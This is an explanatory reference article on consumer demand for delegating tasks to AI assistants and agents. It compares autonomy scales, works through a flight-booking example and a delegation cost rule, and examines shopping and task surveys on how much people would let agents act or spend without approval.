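# What people want to delegate to AI assistants, and how that demand shapes the autonomy of AI products

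## The difference between advising and acting

An AI assistant is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. In their first years these assistants mostly gave advice in a broad sense, including answers, drafts, recipes and lists of hotels, and users took any further steps themselves.

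Developers have since connected the models to web browsers, payment systems, email accounts and programming tools, so that an assistant can buy the thing it recommends or send the message it has drafted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used products of this sort, 24 of which were released or gained major new abilities to act during 2024 and 2025. Researchers now study how much of this acting people want, for which tasks and on what conditions. The answers matter because developers decide how much a product may do before it has to ask, and their customers' wishes are one possible influence on that decision.

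### Assistants, agents, delegation and autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as paying, sending messages or running code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, defines the term similarly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of American adults by Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition. It told respondents that an agent interprets inputs, makes decisions and acts independently towards goals the user has set. The difference matters when comparing results, because a chatbot that runs one short calculation on request counts as an agent in Anthropic's study, while Wheeler's respondents were picturing something that works on its own.

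The same product is often an assistant at one moment and an agent at the next. A chatbot may answer a question about Denver and then, one request later, spend money on a trip there. Staufer and colleagues consider this a hazard because users may not realise which requests will set off real actions.

Delegation means giving an assistant a task to carry out, with some authority to decide how, instead of asking it for advice. Bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, which gives the person a chance to catch the mistake, but a bad action has already happened by the time anyone checks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation, though this is doubtful for consumers. A traveller whose assistant books the wrong flight may well still have to pay for it.

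Autonomy is how much an assistant does and decides without a person's approval. It differs from capability, which is how well the assistant can do the task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before every action, or let a crude one run unattended on a simple job. Anthropic instead describes autonomy as emerging from the model's behaviour, the user's way of supervising and the product's design together. The two views are compatible if the developer sets the range and the starting point, the user chooses within that range, and the model sometimes stops to ask. The user's wishes are then only one influence on how long an agent works without interruption, so an uninterrupted hour is, on its own, poor evidence of what the user wanted.

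### One flight, five steps

Suppose a traveller in Boston wants to fly to Denver on a Friday in June and expects to pay about $300. An assistant could help in at least five ways.

1. **It suggests.** The assistant compares fares and recommends a morning flight. The traveller goes to the airline's website and books it, or doesn't.
2. **It prepares the booking.** The assistant selects the flight, fills in the passenger's details and stops at the payment page. The traveller checks the form and presses the button.
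3. **It books after approval.** The assistant shows the exact flight and price and waits. After a yes, it pays and files the confirmation.
4. **It books within a price limit.** The traveller gives permission beforehand for any nonstop flight that Friday under $300. The assistant watches fares, perhaps for days, and buys when one qualifies.
5. **It books and rebooks freely.** The assistant knows only that the traveller must be in Denver by Friday evening. It picks a flight and pays, and it may later cancel and rebook if the fare drops or the schedule changes. The traveller reads about it afterwards.

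The second and third steps are similar because in both, the traveller sees the actual purchase before any money is spent. The fourth step is a larger change because the traveller approves a description and the assistant finds something to match it. A $280 nonstop flight on Friday would match "nonstop, Friday, under $300" even if it landed at midnight and charged extra for a suitcase.

Payment companies have had to make the same distinction, because a bank needs to know who authorised a charge. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, has two modes. In "Human Present", the user sees the finished checkout and approves it. In "Human Not Present", the user signs a set of constraints, the agent assembles a purchase and signs it with its own digital key, and the merchant checks the purchase against the constraints. The protocol requires ordinary,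 predictable code for that check, so a language model cannot override a limit. It also recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows, and it bars an agent from trying a second purchase on the same permission until the first is rejected.

Flight bookings illustrate both modes. For the third step, PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a traveller who sets a budget, lets the agent coordinate a flight and a hotel, and then approves both bookings together. For the fourth, the payments firm Worldline gives the example of an instruction to buy a particular one-way flight once its price falls below €300.

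However, the traveller's permission may not be enough. In November 2026 United Airlines barred unauthorised third-party AI agents from booking flights, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, as CBS News reported in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). A traveller on that airline who wants the fourth step may have to settle for the first. A low rate of delegation can therefore be due to sellers' refusal as easily as buyers' reluctance.

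### Two meanings of "more autonomy"

How much of the work the assistant does and who makes the final decision can vary separately, though the five steps combine them. From the first step to the third, the assistant takes over nearly all the work while the user still makes the final decision. The fourth step adds little work, but the assistant now makes the decision to buy. A traveller could also pick out two flights and let the assistant choose between them and pay, which gives the assistant little work but real authority.

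A company that announces a "more autonomous" assistant may mean that the assistant can finish longer jobs, or that it asks permission less often. People may welcome the first change but dislike the second. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, makes a related distinction between the decisions an agent is allowed to make and how independently it carries them out in practice.

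The survey by Wheeler and colleagues suggests that ordinary users make a similar distinction. Respondents who accepted at least a little automation of a task used their own words to describe how they wanted the AI to do it. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 48 per cent included a request for the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself, 66 per cent included a request for help or collaboration, and about a quarter included both. One participant described the third step almost exactly: an assistant that would find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

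Only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the last word for the person. Some respondents probably took approval for granted, and others may not have cared about it, but we can't tell the two groups apart from answers to an open question. In the survey's ratings, Wheeler and colleagues found practically no relation between how much collaboration people thought a task needed and how much of it they wanted automated, after adjusting for trust and other factors. If work and human involvement were opposite ends of one scale, people who thought a task needed more collaboration should have wanted less of it automated. However, people who wanted the AI to take a leading role also wanted it to do more of the task, so how much work the AI does and how involved the person stays are distinct but related.

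Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. But a machine that does a lot while deciding very little is hard to place on a single scale. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens instead divided a task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the third step of the flight example, the assistant handles every stage except choosing the action, which is left to the traveller.

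Feng and colleagues build their scale around the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and execution with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action, and an observer can watch the work and switch the agent off. These roles only roughly fit the flight example.

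| Step | Who does the booking | Who makes the final decision | Nearest user role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Traveller | Traveller | Operator |
| Prepares the booking | Mostly the assistant | Traveller | Operator or collaborator |
| Books after approval | Assistant | Traveller | Approver |
| Books within a price limit | Assistant | Assistant, inside the traveller's limits | Approver |
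| Books and rebooks freely | Assistant | Assistant | Observer |

The approver's role covers both the third and fourth steps, but the traveller makes the final decision in only one of them. A product can therefore be at the second-highest level of this scale while its user still approves or rejects every purchase. The consultant has no row because that role applies partway through the job, when an assistant might ask whether a stopover is acceptable.

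Labels from different scales are easily confused. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents Feng's levels alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues. The earlier scale uses "consultant" for an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, while Feng's uses it for the human, with the agent in charge. Whether fully autonomous agents exist also depends on the scale. *Defining AI Agents* repeats a 2025 judgement that none are yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues, applying Feng's roles, place some browser and business agents at the top level.

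### When delegating is worth it

A simple rule helps to explain why the same person might hand over one booking and keep another. It is this reference's own simplification, and none of the studies uses it as a formula:

**Delegate if the value of the time saved > (chance of error × loss from an error) + cost of supervising + value placed on choosing oneself.**

Suppose the assistant saves the traveller $20 worth of time. It gets the booking wrong 3 per cent of the time, and a wrong booking wastes the whole $300 ticket, so the expected loss is $9. Checking on the assistant takes $4 worth of attention. The traveller also likes picking flights, or at least dislikes having somebody else pick them, and would pay $5 to keep the choice. These costs total $18, less than the $20 saved, so the traveller delegates.

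At an error rate of 5 per cent, the expected loss rises to $15 and the total to $24, so the traveller books the flight personally. The tipping point is an error rate of about 3.7 per cent. A refundable ticket can encourage delegation as much as a large improvement in the software, because a mistake then costs only $50 in fees and trouble. At the same 5 per cent error rate, the expected loss is $2.50 and the total $11.50, so delegating is clearly worthwhile, and it remains so until the assistant gets more than one booking in five wrong.

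The rule also gives a reason for limited delegation, in which the assistant does the work while the person sets limits, approves key steps or keeps the final decision. In the example of the non-refundable ticket and the 5 per cent error rate, reading the final details before payment might take another $3 of attention and catch half the mistakes. The expected loss would then fall to $7.50 and supervision would rise to $7, for a total of $19.50, just under the $20. This works only if the traveller reads the details, and Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve actions as a formality.

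Horvitz weighed similar trade-offs for software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which discusses a scheduling program called LookOut and the problem of combining automated services with direct control by the user. Mutlu, a professor of interaction design, summarises the analysis as two probability thresholds that determine whether a program should act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz's calculation is for the program to make, while the rule above is for the person deciding whether to delegate the task at all.

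The rule leaves out a good deal. People make booking mistakes too, so the error term should count only the extra ones. Nobody knows a new product's true error rate, so people act on their trust in it. Someone with little money may also fear a $300 loss more than the average suggests, and the rule omits harm to third parties. Still, the survey by Wheeler and colleagues is consistent with the rule. People tended to want more automation when they had more trust or expected greater savings, and less when they worried about a less fulfilling life. The value of choosing is the least familiar term, though economists have measured it in experiments.

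### Three kinds of evidence

Surveys record what people say they would let an assistant do. They can cover tasks that no product yet performs and can include questions about people's reasons, but they cannot show what the same people would do with their own money at stake. Their results also depend on who is sampled. All 289 respondents in the study by Wheeler and colleagues had used AI before, and 88 per cent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

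Usage records show what people actually let an assistant do. They leave out people who chose not to use one, and they seldom show whether users prefer a setting or have just left the default in place. Anthropic makes the second point about its programming agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval of each action. Users who switch that off as they gain experience may be growing more trusting, or they may be setting the product to suit a preference they had from the start. Anthropic's data is also incomplete because an agent that looks unsupervised in it may have a person checking the results later.

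Experiments with real money make participants pay for their choices. They come closest to showing what causes people to delegate, because researchers can change one condition at a time. Their weakness is that the tasks are unlike ordinary life. When someone gives up fifty cents to keep control of a laboratory game, we learn something about their wish to choose, but little about whether they would want an assistant to book their flight.

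## What shoppers say they would let an AI agent do

Pollsters ask about shopping more than any other kind of delegation. Payment companies, advertisers and consultancies want to know whether people will let software spend their money, so they pay for surveys of stated willingness, meaning what people say they would let an assistant do. Headline figures from 2026 range from 9 per cent to 80 per cent, and both of those figures come from the same respondents.

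### One survey, very different answers

The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries online in January 2026. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80 per cent would consider delegating at least one daily activity to a personal agent, while 9 per cent would let one shop autonomously. Both figures have the same sample and sponsor, so the 71-point gap must be due to differences in the questions.

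In between, about 74 per cent would tell an agent to carry out specific jobs strictly on instructions, such as returning shoes, negotiating a deal or renewing a subscription. Another result is that 32 per cent would ask it to choose a purchase within limits such as a budget. Accenture calls this "delegated decision-making", but the person still checks the choice before approving payment. This is the third step in the flight example, where the assistant books after the person says yes.

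The 9 per cent who chose Accenture's highest level of autonomy would let an agent start and complete purchases within boundaries they had set. Accenture's sample request is for groceries at no more than $200 a week. This is the fourth step, buying within a limit, not the fifth, free action.

The same publication leads with a bolder claim, that 74 per cent would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. This can be consistent with the 9 per cent figure because it is a comparison, and someone who would give neither a credit card can still trust the agent more.

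### The main surveys side by side

Several other organisations have asked about more than one step of shopping, which makes their results easier to interpret. PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa subsidiary commissioned, covers the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Visa (2026) and the pollster Morning Consult surveyed Americans. Gartner (2026), a research firm whose clients include marketing departments, asked a small American sample about narrowing down products and deciding what to buy.

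Other surveys asked about the purchase itself. CXM's *Consumers Will Let AI Shop for Them, Just Don’t Touch the Card* (2026) reports that Radial, which stores and ships goods for retailers, asked people whether they would order through an AI assistant and how closely they would supervise it. RTB House, an advertising technology firm, tested a spending limit with and without a right of return, according to Retail Dive. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* describes another research firm's survey about autonomous payment under rules the shopper had set in advance.

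| Survey and sponsor | Sample and date | What people would accept, with the nearest of the five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, for Accenture | 25,590 people, 16 countries, January 2026 | Specific tasks on instruction: 74% (step 2 or 3). A choice within limits that the person approves before payment: 32% (step 3). Buying within limits: 9% (step 4) |
| PYMNTS Intelligence, for Visa Acceptance Solutions | 5,241 people, 3 countries, March 2026 | Search and comparison: 56% (step 1). Agent starts a purchase, person approves it: 44% (step 3). Access to saved payment details: 35% (step 3 or 4). Full autonomy: 6% (step 5) |
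| Visa, with Morning Consult | 2,000 US adults, January–February 2026 | Comfortable with AI comparing prices: 58% (step 1). Completing a purchase: 38% (step 3 or 4). Spending without limits: 27% (step 5) |
| Gartner, own survey | 322 US consumers, January 2026 | Narrowing choices of household supplies: 31% (step 1). Making purchase decisions: at most 11% in any category (step 4) |
| Radial, in CXM | Two surveys of 1,000 consumers, published March 2026 | Open to ordering through an AI assistant: 58% (step 3 or 4). Action only with approval at each step: 34% (step 3). Suggestions only: 23% (step 1) |
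| RTB House, in Retail Dive | US millennials in a four-country survey of over 1,800 | Buying within a $250 budget: about a third. The same with seven-day returns: 42% (both step 4) |
| Forrester, own survey | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada, April | Uncomfortable with autonomous payment, even with limits and rules set in advance: about 75% (step 4) |

Assigning some rows to a step required judgement, because the questions are vague about who makes the final decision. Still, sorting the results by step removes much of the disagreement. At the first step, the PYMNTS Intelligence and Visa figures are two points apart, and McKinsey's *AI to browse but not to buy* gives a similar figure for Europe, where 56 per cent are comfortable with AI suggesting options while people make the final decision. Gartner's figure is lower, at 31 per cent, perhaps because an agent that narrows a list makes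 part of the decision by removing options the shopper never sees.

Results are also similar for the loosely worded question of whether people would let AI make purchases for them. Visa's figure for completing a purchase is 38 per cent. The marketing company Quad got 39 per cent for everyday purchases and 34 per cent for larger ones, according to Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*. The polling company YouGov found that 42 per cent of 1,000 Americans were very or somewhat likely to do it. The samples are separate, and chance alone would produce about the four-point spread seen for the broadest wording.

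### Where the disagreement remains

Even after sorting by step, the survey results differ most at the fourth, where the agent buys within limits. Accenture's figure is 9 per cent. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 45 per cent would allow orders that follow rules they had set, and 61 per cent would let an agent order automatically under some condition. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that in a survey by the marketing agency Croud, 69 per cent of Americans would let AI buy something without their approval of the individual transaction.

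This is partly due to how the pollsters count. PYMNTS Intelligence offered eleven conditions for automatic ordering, including a 24-hour cancellation window, a price below a chosen threshold and the return of a hard-to-find item to stock. Only 22 per cent chose the most popular, the cancellation window. The 61 per cent seems to include everyone who picked at least one condition. The eleven percentages add up to 198, so those people would have picked about three each. No single set of rules would satisfy all of them, so fewer than 61 per cent of shoppers would probably switch on automatic ordering in any one product. Croud's "something" is similarly broad, because the 69 per cent includes people who would let AI reorder dishwasher tablets and nothing else.

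Answers also vary by country. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 31 per cent of Americans said they would never allow autonomous ordering, compared with 12 per cent of Brazilians and 9 per cent of people in the United Arab Emirates. An average across several countries can therefore differ widely from the figure for any one of them.

Other contradictions seem to come from vague questions and imprecise answers. In Visa's survey with Morning Consult, 60 per cent would not let AI spend any amount without approval, yet 27 per cent were comfortable with AI spending autonomously without limits. If both figures are right, at most 40 per cent would allow any unsupervised spending, and about two-thirds of them would accept it without a limit. That is hard to believe when only 6 per cent of the PYMNTS Intelligence sample would grant full autonomy. Some respondents were probably expressing general goodwill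 towards the technology.

Reporters sometimes make answers to vague survey questions sound more specific. The Paypers, a payments news site, wrote that Visa's 38 per cent were comfortable with AI completing a purchase "autonomously", a word Visa had not used for that figure. Visa's wording could also include people who want to confirm the purchase themselves.

### The 54 and 23 per cent in *Fortune*

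*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that by the 2026 holiday season 54 per cent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. These figures answer separate questions, though they can be read as one finding. The article cites a Morning Consult poll that Visa commissioned in October.

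The 23 per cent is older and comes from another pollster. *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026) attributes it to Visa's Trust Index, for which the Harris Poll surveyed 2,065 American adults in late May. The basis for the 54 per cent is less clear. Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (2026), a *USA Today* story about the October poll, gives it as the share who were comfortable with AI suggesting gift ideas, whereas *Fortune* gives it as a figure for past use. The poll may have contained two questions with the same result, or somebody may have confused willingness with past use.

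In either case, the 31-point difference is not the share of Americans who browse with AI but refuse to pay with it, because different people answered the two polls, months apart, and a person can trust AI with a payment without ever having shopped with it. The contrast between advice and payment is real, but the surveys that asked the same people both questions are better evidence for it.

### Comfort, plans and purchases

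Whether a survey asks about comfort or plans can matter as much as which shopping step it asks about. In Visa's October poll, 61 per cent of respondents were comfortable with AI comparing prices. Sataua (2026) reports in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* that when Bank of America asked Americans about the same holiday season, only 17 per cent planned to use AI to compare prices or deals. Comparing prices is the first step in both surveys and involves no delegated spending, so fear of a wrong purchase can't explain the 44-point gap. People can be comfortable with AI comparing prices without having any reason to use it, while planning to use it implies at least some reason.

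Survey results for the previous season had a similar spread. Deloitte (2025) found that 33 per cent of 4,000 American consumers planned to use generative AI for holiday shopping. In a Morning Consult poll for the telephone company AT&T that November, only 9 per cent said they were more likely to use AI than to find gifts by other means, according to Quirk's. Someone who expects to ask a chatbot for ideas but rely mainly on a search engine would count only towards the first figure.

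In Bank of America's survey, the share of Americans who did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping rose from 49 per cent in 2025 to 72 per cent in 2026. The bank used the same wording both years, so a changed question does not explain the rise. Among those who did not plan to use it, 42 per cent gave personal or ethical reasons, 37 per cent said it took away the personal side of giving, and 26 per cent distrusted the recommendations. People who want to choose gifts themselves may not mind who chooses everyday items such as batteries. The bank also asked only about intentions, so its survey does not show whether people are using AI less. Adobe, whose software many online shops use, expected visits to American retail sites from AI tools to rise by 130 per cent over the same season.

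People tend to overstate what they would do when nothing is at stake, which economists call hypothetical bias. They usually measure it by asking one group whether they would buy something at a given price and offering another group the real thing at that price. If 60 per cent of the first group say yes and 30 per cent of the second group pay, the hypothetical answers overstate demand by a factor of two. None of the shopping surveys above included a real offer.

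In Radial's survey, 58 per cent of shoppers were open to placing an order through an AI assistant, but only 6 per cent had done so. Some of the others had probably never had the chance, since few shops accepted such orders, and some may have seen no reason to try it yet. The 52-point gap therefore shouldn't be treated as bias, especially since being open to ordering this way doesn't mean planning to do it by a particular date.

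Respondents also have to imagine the agent, and they may imagine a reliable one, leaving out the time they would spend checking its work. In a separate Gartner survey of 846 Americans in late 2025, 54 per cent of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase said they had to double-check everything it told them, and 62 per cent said its information ended up wasting their time. When Visa tried out existing shopping agents in 2026, many misunderstood what the shopper wanted.

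Survey answers can also understate what shoppers will eventually accept. Visa's chief American economist, Michael Brown, told *USA Today* that consumers were once very hesitant to bank online. Forrester is more cautious, pointing out that Apple Pay took over a decade to reach one in four online adults in the United States, despite its obvious convenience. Low willingness in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about 2036, but it is fairly good evidence that there is no pent-up demand for unsupervised buying yet.

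### Who answers and who pays for the answers

A survey can also mislead by over-representing people who already like AI. In Accenture's *How to Win Friends and Influence Algorithms* (2026), 71 per cent of respondents expected generative AI to influence at least half of their spending in the following year. The figure was 83 per cent among weekly users of generative AI, who made up 57 per cent of the sample, which implies about 55 per cent among everyone else. Asking the same question only of weekly users would have produced a result 12 points higher than Accenture's.

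Headline writers can do the same by choosing a subgroup. *82% of Gen Z is open to using AI for holiday shopping* (Lawrence, 2026), an article written for Visa, takes its headline figure from the most enthusiastic age group in a poll where the figure for all adults was 65 per cent. The help was mostly price comparison, gift suggestions and discounts, so even the 82 per cent figure is weak evidence of willingness to delegate.

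Sponsors have an interest in the results, and low figures can serve them as well as high ones. In Visa's Trust Index, the clearest case, 23 per cent of respondents trust generative AI with payments, rising to 61 per cent when Visa handles the transaction. Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, presents this gap as the problem that Visa can solve, so both figures help to sell the company's services.

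Some of the 38-point rise may reflect protections that people expect from Visa, since cardholders may associate the name with fraud protection and refunds. However, when Visa's earlier survey with Morning Consult asked about types of company instead of brands, 35 per cent trusted AI systems backed by a payment network and 28 per cent trusted independent agents, a difference of only seven points. Most of the 38-point rise is therefore more likely to reflect familiarity with the brand, or the question's wording, than a considered view of how agents should pay.

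### What the more independent polls add

Polls by news organisations and research institutes deserve more weight because their sponsors don't sell shopping agents or payment services, but these polls have mostly asked about related subjects. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* comes from a July 2025 poll of a probability-based panel, whose members the pollster selects at random instead of accepting volunteers. Florida Politics reported that 60 per cent of Americans in the poll used AI to find information at least some of the time, and that fewer used it for shopping. This is a useful check on commercial surveys in which nearly everyone seems to be an AI shopper, but it concerns getting advice from AI rather than letting it make purchases.

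In a March 2026 CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,500 adults, people who would not want AI handling their finances were also more likely to oppose the military using it for analysis, according to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*. Answers about personal finances may therefore partly reflect people's opinion of AI in general, which is a reason not to treat them as forecasts of what people would do with a specific product.

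YouGov's smaller survey is the most relevant, although a guest on the company's talk show helped to design it. EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* reports on what appears to be the same survey, and says that 28 per cent of likely adopters wanted to approve every purchase, whatever its size. If 42 per cent of adults are likely adopters and the other 72 per cent of that group would let at least some purchases through without approval, about 30 per cent of all adults would accept the fourth step for something. Forrester's result implies 25 per cent at most. Gartner's figure is 11 per cent, plus or minus roughly three points if the sample was random.

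Gartner and Forrester sell research and have their own reasons to publish striking numbers, but neither needs shoppers to trust agents. A reasonable estimate from these three sources is that between a tenth and a third of US adults would let an agent buy within limits they had set, though the figure depends heavily on what it is buying. Croud's 69 per cent is well above that range. A later YouGov poll used a better question for this purpose, asking how much people would be comfortable with an agent spending "without your final approval", which gives the dollar amount at which a person's fourth step ends.

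### A $250 limit with free returns

Suppose a shopper agrees to let an agent buy a jacket for up to $250, provided that returns are free. It isn't clear whether this person wants the agent to choose on its own or wants protection in case it chooses badly.

The delegation rule from the flight example helps to separate the two. Suppose the agent saves $20 worth of time but has a 10 per cent chance of buying a jacket the shopper can't use. Supervision costs $4, and the shopper would pay $5 to keep the choice. Without returns, the expected loss is $25 and the total cost is $34, so the shopper refuses. With free returns, a bad jacket costs perhaps $15 in trouble, so the total falls to $10.50 and the shopper accepts, as the traveller did with a refundable ticket. A second shopper, who values choosing at $20, refuses either way, because free returns reduce only the cost of mistakes and the total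 is still $25.50.

On this reading, someone who says yes only with returns is willing to let the agent decide but worries about losing money. RTB House's survey suggests that such people are a minority of those who accept. Forty-two per cent of American millennials would let an agent buy something for up to $250 if they could return it within seven days, and about a third would do so without that right. So roughly four-fifths of the acceptances did not depend on returns. However, the $250 limit, which also caps the loss, applied in both versions, and RTB House did not test how many would accept without it.

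Another possibility is that free returns let shoppers keep the final decision. A shopper may let the agent order a jacket without approval, then try it on at home and decide whether to keep it. The delegation is still limited, because the shopper can veto the purchase after delivery. This works much better for jackets than for flights.

The safeguards shoppers ask for suggest that they want control as well as compensation. In Radial's survey, reported by Chain Store Age, 53 per cent would require approval before any purchase goes through, and 39 per cent would need to be able to review or cancel one without penalty. PYMNTS Intelligence found a smaller difference, with 37 per cent wanting approval beforehand and 32 per cent wanting a day to cancel without penalty. Its respondents most often asked for human support if something went wrong (40 per cent).

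A survey could test whether shoppers want protection from an agent's mistakes or the final say over purchases by offering two kinds of refund. One would cover only the agent's mistakes, such as a jacket in the wrong size, and the other would cover any change of mind. Shoppers who want protection from mistakes should value the two refunds almost equally, while those who want the final say should accept only the second.

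## Which tasks people want to hand over and which they want to keep

Shopping is only a small part of what an assistant could do. A person who would never let software choose a jacket might gladly let it cancel old subscriptions or answer routine email. Wheeler and colleagues compared a much wider range of tasks than the shopping surveys did. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults using a set of 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

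Respondents had to assume that an AI system could do the task completely, then rate how much of it they would want the system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). They also named a price for an automated version of the task, both as a single service and as a monthly subscription.

| Area of life | Example of a task | Average wish to delegate (0–4) | Median one-off price | Median monthly price |
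|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 | $5 | $3 |
| Communication | Drafting messages and emails | 2.37 | $6.50 | $5 |
| Learning | Making flashcards and quizzes | 2.26 | $10 | $5 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 | $10 | $5 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 | $10 | $5 |
| Work | Preparing expense claims | 1.96 | $15 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 | $10 | $5 |
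| Creative work | Writing stories or articles | 1.93 | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health | Writing a journal | 1.51 | $5 | $2 |

In 15 per cent of the answers, people wanted to hand over the entire task, in 16 per cent they wanted to keep all of it, and the rest fell in between. These percentages count answers rather than people, since the same person might want to hand over all of a translation and keep all of a journal. "The entire amount" refers only to the work, so some of those who chose it may still want to approve the result.

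Mental health is the only area that clearly stands apart. The average scores for the other eight areas lie within half a point of each other. In mental health, 31.8 per cent of answers were for no automation, about three times the share for travel. Personal finance has an average near the middle of the scale but more people than usual at both ends, with 18.7 per cent wanting no automation and 17.0 per cent wanting full automation.

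An average for a whole area can also hide large differences between its tasks. "Work", for example, includes both preparing expense claims and evaluating job applicants. Each task received only about 58 ratings, so Wheeler and colleagues did not rank the tasks individually. They did look at how people described the help they wanted, which differed greatly between tasks. For scheduling appointments, 77 per cent of descriptions asked the AI to carry out the task itself, while for support in emotional distress, 92 per cent asked for help or collaboration.

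The sample leans towards people who like AI. Sixty-two per cent of respondents had a positive attitude to it, more than half used a chatbot at least daily, and just over half were under 35. The averages are therefore probably too high for Americans in general. The ranking of the areas may be more representative, though people who avoid AI could object to some areas much more than to others. None of the respondents tried a working agent, so the results reflect only stated willingness.

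### What a coefficient of 0.47 on trust means

Wheeler and colleagues used regression to find out who wants more automation. Regression estimates how an outcome differs between cases that differ in one respect but match in the others the researchers measured. The strongest predictor was trust in the AI agent to complete the task, with a coefficient of 0.47.

The model predicts that someone who trusts the agent "a lot" will rate their wish to delegate a task 0.47 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than someone who trusts it "a moderate amount", one point lower on the trust scale. This comparison assumes that the two people rate the same task and match on everything else in the model, including age, income, experience with AI and expected savings. Between someone who doesn't trust the agent at all and someone who trusts it completely, the predicted difference is 1.9 points, almost half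 the scale.

The other predictors were weaker. People who had already used AI for the task scored 0.16 points higher. Each extra point of expected savings added 0.07, and each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling subtracted 0.08. Wanting the AI to take the lead in a team added 0.20, but that is nearly the same as wanting to hand over the task.

Trust also helps explain why mental health comes last. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in the agent was 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health. Multiplying that gap by 0.47 gives 0.39, a little under half of the 0.89-point difference in the wish to delegate. This estimate assumes that trust matters equally in both areas, which Wheeler and colleagues did not test.

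None of this shows that trust causes people to delegate. The survey asked about trust twelve questions after it asked how much of the task people wanted automated. Someone who has just said that an AI should do a lot of the work may adjust the trust rating to match. People who badly want to get rid of a chore also have a motive for believing that a machine can handle it. Or a third factor may raise both answers, such as the task being too simple to get badly wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run an experiment that changes people's trust, for example by showing a random half of the respondents evidence that the agent is reliable. Without such an experiment, a developer that raised its users' trust by a point couldn't count on any particular rise in delegation.

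It is also odd that trust matters so much, because the question told people to assume the AI could do the task completely. Perhaps respondents didn't fully accept the assumption. They may also have been thinking about whose interests the agent would serve, not just whether it was competent.

Concern about privacy had almost no association with the wish to delegate, with a coefficient of 0.003. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, runs from −0.04 to 0.04, so going from no concern to extreme concern would probably shift the wish to delegate by less than 0.2 points. People were still worried about privacy, most of all in mental health and personal finance.

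The finding is narrow because the model compares people with equal trust in the agent. If worry about personal data makes someone trust the agent less, and lower trust makes them keep the task, the model counts the whole effect as an effect of trust. The same is true of people's general attitude to AI, which had no clear effect of its own either. Respondents who rejected automation could tick concerns about their data as a reason, but Wheeler and colleagues did not publish a count of those answers, which would help.

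### What people would pay

The median price across all tasks was $10 for a single use and $5 a month. About three in ten answers were zero in both cases. The median is the right figure here because a few answers were extreme. One person's offer of $200,000 adds about $82 to the average of the 2,429 usable answers.

The table shows that people don't offer the most money for the tasks they most want to hand over. Travel ranks first among the tasks people want to delegate but ties with mental health for the lowest one-off price, while work ranks sixth and has the highest price. Part of the reason may be that travellers are used to free booking sites and that people can claim work costs back as expenses.

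Wheeler and colleagues found a similar split when they analysed the amounts. People who wanted more automation or trusted the AI more were more likely to pay something, but among those who would pay, neither factor predicted a higher price. Expected savings predicted both whether people would pay and how much. A strong wish to delegate is therefore an unreliable guide to revenue for companies deciding what to build. The amounts are also hypothetical, so they are probably too high. Adding up the monthly prices would not give the value of a general assistant, because people priced each task separately.

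### What workers want and what experts think is feasible

At work, the person who does a task usually doesn't decide whether to automate it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the people who do the tasks. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks that can be done on a computer, taken from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of jobs. Workers rated only tasks they knew, and before answering they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. The main question was almost the same as Wheeler's, and workers answered it on a scale from 1 to 5.

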